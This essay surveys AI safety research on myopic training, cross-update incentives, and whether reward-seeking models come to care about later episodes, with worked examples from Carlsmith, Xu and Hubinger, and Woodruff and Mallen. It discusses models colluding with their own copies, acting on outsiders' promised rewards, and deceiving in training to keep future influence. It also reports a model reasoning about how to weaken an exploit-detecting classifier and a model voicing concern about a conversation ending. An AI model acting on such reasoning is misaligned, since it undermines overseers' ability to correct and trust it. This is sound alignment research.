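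*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that earlier discussions paid too little attention to developers repeatedly testing a model and adjusting its training. In one of its examples of a cross-update incentive, developers offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour and retrain it before release if it accepts. A model that refuses gives up reward now but keeps its influence later. Reinforcement learning on that reward alone would favour accepting, but the developers' decision about which model to release favours refusing, and that decision acts on the combined result of every update in the run.

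An experiment on a different kind of loop offers a way to estimate the size of such effects. In *Value dynamics*, a model with 4 or 7 billion parameters writes six answers to each prompt, a judge keeps two, and the model trains on those. The experimenter first gave the model a distinctive trait, such as a taste for risky gambles, and then tracked it from round to round. Two measurements predicted the change. Spread is how much the trait varies among the answers, as a standard deviation, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences:

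shift in the trait ≈ spread × agreement

From first-round measurements alone, this rule predicted the trait's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. Most of the change came in the first few rounds. Once the answers had become alike, there were no differences left to select on. In one test, the trait started to move again after the experimenter added answers from the original model.

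The rule is a version of the breeder's equation from genetics, which also includes a factor for how strict the selection is. Keeping two of six gives a factor close to 1, and keeping the best of 14 gives about 1.7. Suppose a developer chooses among 14 checkpoints that sacrifice present reward for later reward in 10% of cases on average. The standard deviation of this rate is 2 percentage points, and its correlation with the final score is 0.3. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint raises the rate by about 1.7 × 0.3 × 2 ≈ 1 point. If an automated loop repeats this 20 times, and new variation appears each time, the rate could rise by about 20 points.

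These figures are invented, but they show what Carlsmith's view depends on. Repeated selection can have a much larger effect than a single choice among finished runs, particularly if the loop copies parameters, as PBT does, so that each round builds on the last. A single choice has little effect unless the candidates already differ widely. None of the 2025–2026 experiments let a model trade present reward for an easier task after an update, so the 2020 unit tests remain the most direct evidence.

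### A checklist for a training run

1. List everything that changes the model's parameters or decides which version survives, including people and AI agents. For each one, note which results it uses and how many updates those results cover.
2. Check whether the model's earlier behaviour could have changed those results. A fixed set of test questions rules this out, provided that nobody can edit the questions or the scoring code. Returning users, co-players and retrained graders do not.
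3. In the training code, check where the return ends, whether a value estimate brings later reward back, and whether a stop-gradient covers every route through the update.
4. Run both unit tests with the same algorithm, outer loop included, and then without the outer loop. Use the real population size and interval, then try larger populations and shorter intervals.
5. Use at least 30 runs and several starting points, including some that begin with cooperation. Compare the results with a control in which the sacrifice brings no later benefit.
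6. For selection that is too expensive to repeat in a test, estimate the number of rounds, how much the candidates differ, and how closely the unwanted behaviour correlates with the score.
7. If the algorithm fails, remove the later result from the score, reset the environment between selections, or swap contexts if the copies are interchangeable. Then repeat the tests, and do so again whenever the algorithm or the outer loop changes.

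## Whether a model trained this way stops caring about later updates

A training run can pass both unit tests and still produce a model that acts to affect what happens after its next update, because many different aims can produce the behaviour that training reinforces in a large network. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger therefore distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, which means that the model itself doesn't care about later consequences. They think that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and that nobody yet knows exactly what myopic cognition is.

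A model with myopic cognition can still know about the future. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. Such a model could know its whole training schedule without ever acting on that knowledge.

### How a longer aim can survive a short return

Suppose a designer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, but Carlsmith points out that it might instead learn to want coins over all time. As long as no episode offers a way to give up coins now for more later, the two aims can earn the same reward. Which aim the model learns may then depend on something such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

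A long-term goal may well be simpler than a short-term one, because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes for each maths problem may just want the problem solved, and treat the five minutes as a limit on how it can work. Carlsmith compares this with evolution. Some people care about what happens a trillion years from now, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for effects that far ahead.

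An update seems a particularly unnatural place for a model's concern to stop, because nothing in the model's input normally marks one. To have an aim that ended exactly there, the model would need a concept of an update, which it has had little reason to form. Carlsmith notes that a model may measure time in tokens or clicks instead of hours. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, the task could span several updates when a user takes a week to answer each question.

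The length of the return may also matter. A return that ends at the update can still cover a month of work if updates are that far apart. Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make aims beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, but he calls part of this intuition very hazy.

Designers sometimes use short-term feedback to teach a model a long-term aim. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model to maximise next year's profit but can't wait a year for each reward, so it rewards actions that look likely to be profitable. The model may learn to please the assessor, but if the assessor is good enough, the best policy may be to actually pursue long-term profit. MONA's approval is feedback of this kind, so an objective can be myopic in every technical respect and still teach a model to care about the distant future. Forecasts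 are also an imprecise way to choose between long-term aims. An assessor may be unable to tell a plan for profit from one that also does a lot of harm along the way, whereas a reward based on the real outcome could separate them.

### An objection to the incentivised episode

Carlsmith doubts that such aims will appear mainly because the gradients, by definition, don't directly push a model towards them. A commenter on Carlsmith's text objected that this makes the incentivised episode a confused concept. Even if a designer knows which events cause an update, no definition can settle which aims the update will favour. For example, if researchers could read a network's internals well enough, they could reward the patterns that make up concern for next year. Training would then push directly towards a longer-term aim, even though the reward arrived immediately.

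An invented example shows the limits of the objection. Suppose a model whose goal is to collect coins within ten minutes uses a little effort to track the deadline and averages 9.9 coins, while one whose goal is to collect coins over all time averages 10. Training then favours the longer aim by 0.1 coins, even though the return excludes coins collected after the deadline. But suppose one episode in 20 offers the chance to give up 4 coins for 100 the next day. The model with the longer aim takes the trade, its average falls to 9.8, and training favours the shorter aim. The two averages are equal when one episode in 40 offers the trade.

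Carlsmith allows for the first case. He accepts that a longer aim might earn more reward, perhaps because dropping the time limit frees capacity for collecting coins, and that it is then natural to say training pushes the model towards that aim. He still calls the aim "beyond-episode", because later coins don't affect the gradients. Used this way, the concept remains useful despite the objection, because it identifies the rewards that can count towards an action, and a designer needs to know this when deciding where to end the return. The commenter is right, though, that ending the return doesn't by itself rule out pressure towards longer aims.

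Carlsmith bases a remedy on the second case. He suggests offering the model chances to give up coins now in exchange for coins later, and updating against it when it accepts. He expects this to work best early, before the model understands that it is in training. Whether it reliably removes longer-term aims depends on how varied the trades are and how much inefficiency training allows.

Designers who block cross-update incentives by keeping episodes separate therefore face a tradeoff. Fixed tasks and fresh environments prevent a model from gaining by influencing later episodes. But they also remove the situations in which pursuing a longer-term goal would lower its reward, so training cannot correct that goal.

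### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a small example to examine how a myopic model would behave. In each episode, the model can press a button that gives +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next. A model that always presses gets −9 per episode once the penalties begin, while one that never presses gets 0.

Xu and Hubinger want models that reliably press. Declining gives up reward now for more reward later, and they describe deception in training as the same trade. They assume the model wants reward and values only the present episode. They describe several ways such a model might still not press, even though the penalty for pressing falls on someone else.

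The first depends on the model in the previous episode having been almost the same as the present one and having faced the same choice. If the present model presses, it can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with a penalty of 10. If it declines, its predecessor probably declined. Assuming a perfect match, a model that presses totals 1 − 10 = −9 and one that declines totals 0, so declining looks better by 9, all within the present episode. This reasoning, in which similar reasoners expect to reach the same decision, is called superrationality.

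The match between the model and its predecessor doesn't have to be close. Let c be how much higher the model's estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed is if the model presses than if it declines. The expected reward is then 1 − 10c higher if it presses, so declining looks better once c is above 0.1. For example, if the model puts the chance that its predecessor pressed at 90% if it presses and 70% if it declines, c is 0.2, and the expected reward is 1 − 9 = −8 for pressing and −7 for declining. A single update rarely changes a model enough to bring c below 0.1, so the updates between episodes give little protection against this reasoning.

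A model that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would press, because CDT evaluates an action only by its effects, and nothing the model does now can change what its predecessor did. Pressing is better by 1 whatever the chance that the predecessor pressed. For example, if that chance is 80% whether or not the model presses, pressing is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and declining is worth −8.

### Doubt about one's place in time

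The other main route works through uncertainty, and here even CDT may not help. In Xu and Hubinger's variant, the −10 goes to every model in a time step after the 1,000th. A model that knows it is at step 5 has no selfish reason to hold back. If it can't tell what step it is at, and gives a probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth

1 − 10p

which is negative when p is above 10%. The calculation assumes that a model that presses after step 1,000 is hit by its own penalty. If the penalties came only from earlier presses, doubt about the date would not be enough, and the model would also have to treat those earlier choices as matching its own.

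Xu and Hubinger illustrate the same effect with a prisoner's dilemma in which there is a 50% chance that the two players' actions get swapped. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. With the possible swap, each player in a mixed pair gets (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. A purely selfish player therefore cooperates, because cooperating yields 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. A swap probability of just over a third would be enough. Similarly, a model that is uncertain whose reward its action will affect behaves as if it cared about the reward of every agent it might turn out to be.

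Xu and Hubinger add a case in which a model can press STOP, which earns it 1 and ends the environment, or DEFERENCE, which earns it −1 and gives 10 to the model in the previous episode. A selfish model should press STOP. But it may suspect that it is a simulation run by its earlier self to decide whether a later version should exist, and it might then press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing.

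Behaviour in the button game therefore reveals little about what a model values:

| What the model values | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Takes its predecessor's choice as fixed | Presses |
| Reward in this episode | Expects its predecessor to have chosen alike | Declines |
| Reward in this episode | Thinks it may be one of the models that pay the penalty | Declines if the chance is above 10% |
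| Reward in all episodes | Adds up the consequences | Declines |
| Leaving buttons alone | Follows that aim at each step | Declines |

The last row also comes from Xu and Hubinger, who point out that every sequence of actions fits some myopic aim, so knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. A model that already has longer-term goals may also act to influence its own updates, so pressing doesn't prove that the model is indifferent to them.

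### Training can teach a model to press

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory". A model that followed it would defect against its own copies, break any bargain that rested on shared reasoning, and never be uncertain about which agent it is or what time it is. It would never turn itself into a different kind of agent, or build one. Causal decision theory (CDT) meets most of these conditions but fails the last. A CDT agent can foresee that it will do worse than other agents in many situations, which gives it a reason to change how it decides.

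One reader replied that giving a model this decision theory would probably be about as hard as aligning it. The reader added that being certain of its situation is no protection if the model is certain that it is in a simulation.

A later comment on the post gives more reason for hope, because ordinary training may already push in this direction. As in the daily game, a policy gradient whose return ends with the episode reinforces the selfish action, here pressing, whatever the previous model did. This happens even if the model has a sophisticated argument for declining, because each time it acts on that argument it gets 1 point less than it would have by pressing. Carlsmith describes such algorithms as behaving analogously to causal decision theory.

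The commenter expects policy gradients to reward defecting against copies in prisoner's dilemmas and breaking a promise once it has served its purpose, and to discourage giving in to simulated earlier selves. A reward-seeking model should therefore learn not to collude with its copies, if its training includes similar enough situations. An outer loop that selects whole policies could undo this, as population-based training did in the 2020 experiments.

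Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion about models that pursue only the reward for the current episode. A model that cooperated with its copies in other episodes would sometimes give up reward in its own episode, so training would remove this behaviour.

The argument is right about the gradient, but it applies only if the model sometimes presses. A model that declines 99.9% of the time presses about once in a thousand episodes, and training has a higher reward to reinforce only in those episodes, so a model that never presses stays as it is.

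The commenter had two remaining worries. The first is that training may put little or no pressure on a model's uncertainty about its place in time. A model that thinks it is probably in a simulation may expect the simulator to reward the same actions that training rewards. It then behaves well throughout training, so no update changes the belief. The second worry is that a model that reasons for long enough may adopt longer-term values regardless of what its training rewarded.

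### When episodes affect one another

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models that have come to want reward for its own sake. Such a model might want only the reward that will reinforce its current actions, or it might want reward for every copy that shares its parameters.

By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model may already understand "my reward" as the reward of every copy of itself, because the text it trains on tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, as if all of its conversations belonged to one individual. Developers also often then train the model to have a consistent character.

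Whether training narrows the aim depends on how much the episodes interact. Woodruff and Mallen imagine several copies of a model working on a shared codebase, each rewarded for its own part. A copy that stops to help the others finishes less of its own work and scores lower, so training favours copies that put their own work first. Reinforcement learning on separate, automatically checked tasks has no such interactions, so a model could keep the wider aim throughout training without scoring lower. Woodruff and Mallen expect interactions to become more common as developers train models to work together.

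Woodruff and Mallen also expect the change from one aim to the other to need only a small update, since both aims are for reward and differ only in whose reward counts. A small update could therefore correct the wide aim, but it could also replace the narrow one. For models of the near future, their tentative personal estimates are 55% for the narrow aim and 45% for the wide one, given that the model seeks reward at all. With odds this close to even, a designer could not assume that a model has the narrow aim.

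### Distant incentives

A model that wants only the reward for its present action may still respond to people outside its training run. Mallen raised this possibility in February 2026 in the post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In May, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, warned that such models might respond to "remote incentives" from someone with no access to the AI project.

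The reasoning resembles the doubt about time steps. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for pressing, and an outsider promises a reward of 30 for declining. If the model assigns a 5% chance to the outsider's reward being the one that counts, declining has an expected reward of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and pressing has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The model declines because its beliefs about where reward comes from have changed, even though its objective is still only the reward for this one action, as the designer intended.

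Developers could give a model an incentive to care about distant consequences. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that myopic models often won't care about being caught eventually, at least until developers retroactively train them to care. If a developer stores a model's actions and rewards or penalises them a year later, consequences during that year can affect the gradients, and the incentivised episode grows to a year. A model that expects this may start to behave as if it had already happened. A designer who wants a short horizon would therefore have to rule out late scoring, and the model would have to believe that late scoring won't happen.

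Ordinary training could correct a model's misplaced belief in an outsider's promise, because the model would decline and then miss the developer's point. But this works only if such promises appear in training, so it would not correct belief in one that first appears after release.

Mallen favours trying to shape which kind of reward-seeker emerges, and prefers one that responds only to incentives from its developers and trusts what they tell it about the reward. Developers would have to earn that trust by describing rewards honestly, because a model that keeps learning while deployed would probably find out if they lied.

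Mallen also doubts that a narrow aim will last once a model is in use. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal, either by chance or because its task is unusually ambitious, and pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A mild precedent is Grok, the chatbot on X, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" as the habit spread. If the copies also keep learning from their work, a designer can't assume that the aims they had at the end of training will guide their later behaviour.

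### What the experiments of 2026 measured

No experiment has yet given a large language model the button during training and then checked why the model did or didn't press it. The closest evidence is about whether models seek reward at all.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test for this, developed by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers take copies of a model from different points in a reinforcement learning run and train each copy on invented documents in which its grader favours one thing and some other authority, such as its users or the law, favours another. If later copies side with the grader more than earlier ones do, reinforcement learning has made the model more inclined to pursue whatever produces its reward.

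The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

Neither experiment measures how far ahead a model seeks reward, but the same method could be adapted to do so. One set of documents would describe an action that raises the model's reward in the current episode, and the other would describe an action that raises the reward of its copies after the next update. Comparing versions trained with and without truncating the return at the update would show whether truncation changes the model's goals as well as the behavior that training reinforces.

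The one piece of evidence that a model cares about what happens beyond the episode is weak, according to Woodruff and Mallen. Researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in its rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploits. The model reasoned about how to make the classifier less effective, although nobody would apply the classifier to that episode. But they also note that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation. Neither observation comes from a model trained with the cuts.

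The reason a model seeks reward also matters. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question, and finds that the case for expecting this is strongest for models that seek reward as a means to something later. A test of whether a model favours the grader can give these models the same score as models that want reward for itself.

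### Checking the model's internals

In the replies to *Open Problems with Myopia*, a reader asked how to encourage myopia in a model whose workings nobody understands. Hubinger answered that doing so through behavioural incentives would probably be extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a better understanding of which solutions training tends to find. He cited the experiments by Krueger and colleagues to illustrate the problems.

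Hubinger thought that training would have to act on the model's mechanisms instead. He favoured a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer examines how a model reaches its decisions and penalises signs of unwanted reasoning. The overseer doesn't have to find an input that triggers the unwanted behaviour. In the button case, it would check whether the model's decision depends on later episodes, on its copies' choices or on doubt about the date.

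The button trials with a cut return are still useful, because declining lowers the model's return whatever its reason for declining. A designer could train on some of these trials and hold back others, with different payoffs and no visible button, to test whether the habit carries over. But a model that passes could have any of several aims, and only an inspection of its reasoning could show which one it has. Hubinger's proposal also depends on this kind of inspection. The overseer has to know what myopic reasoning looks like inside a network, and Hubinger said that researchers did not yet understand this well enough to tell the overseer what to look for.
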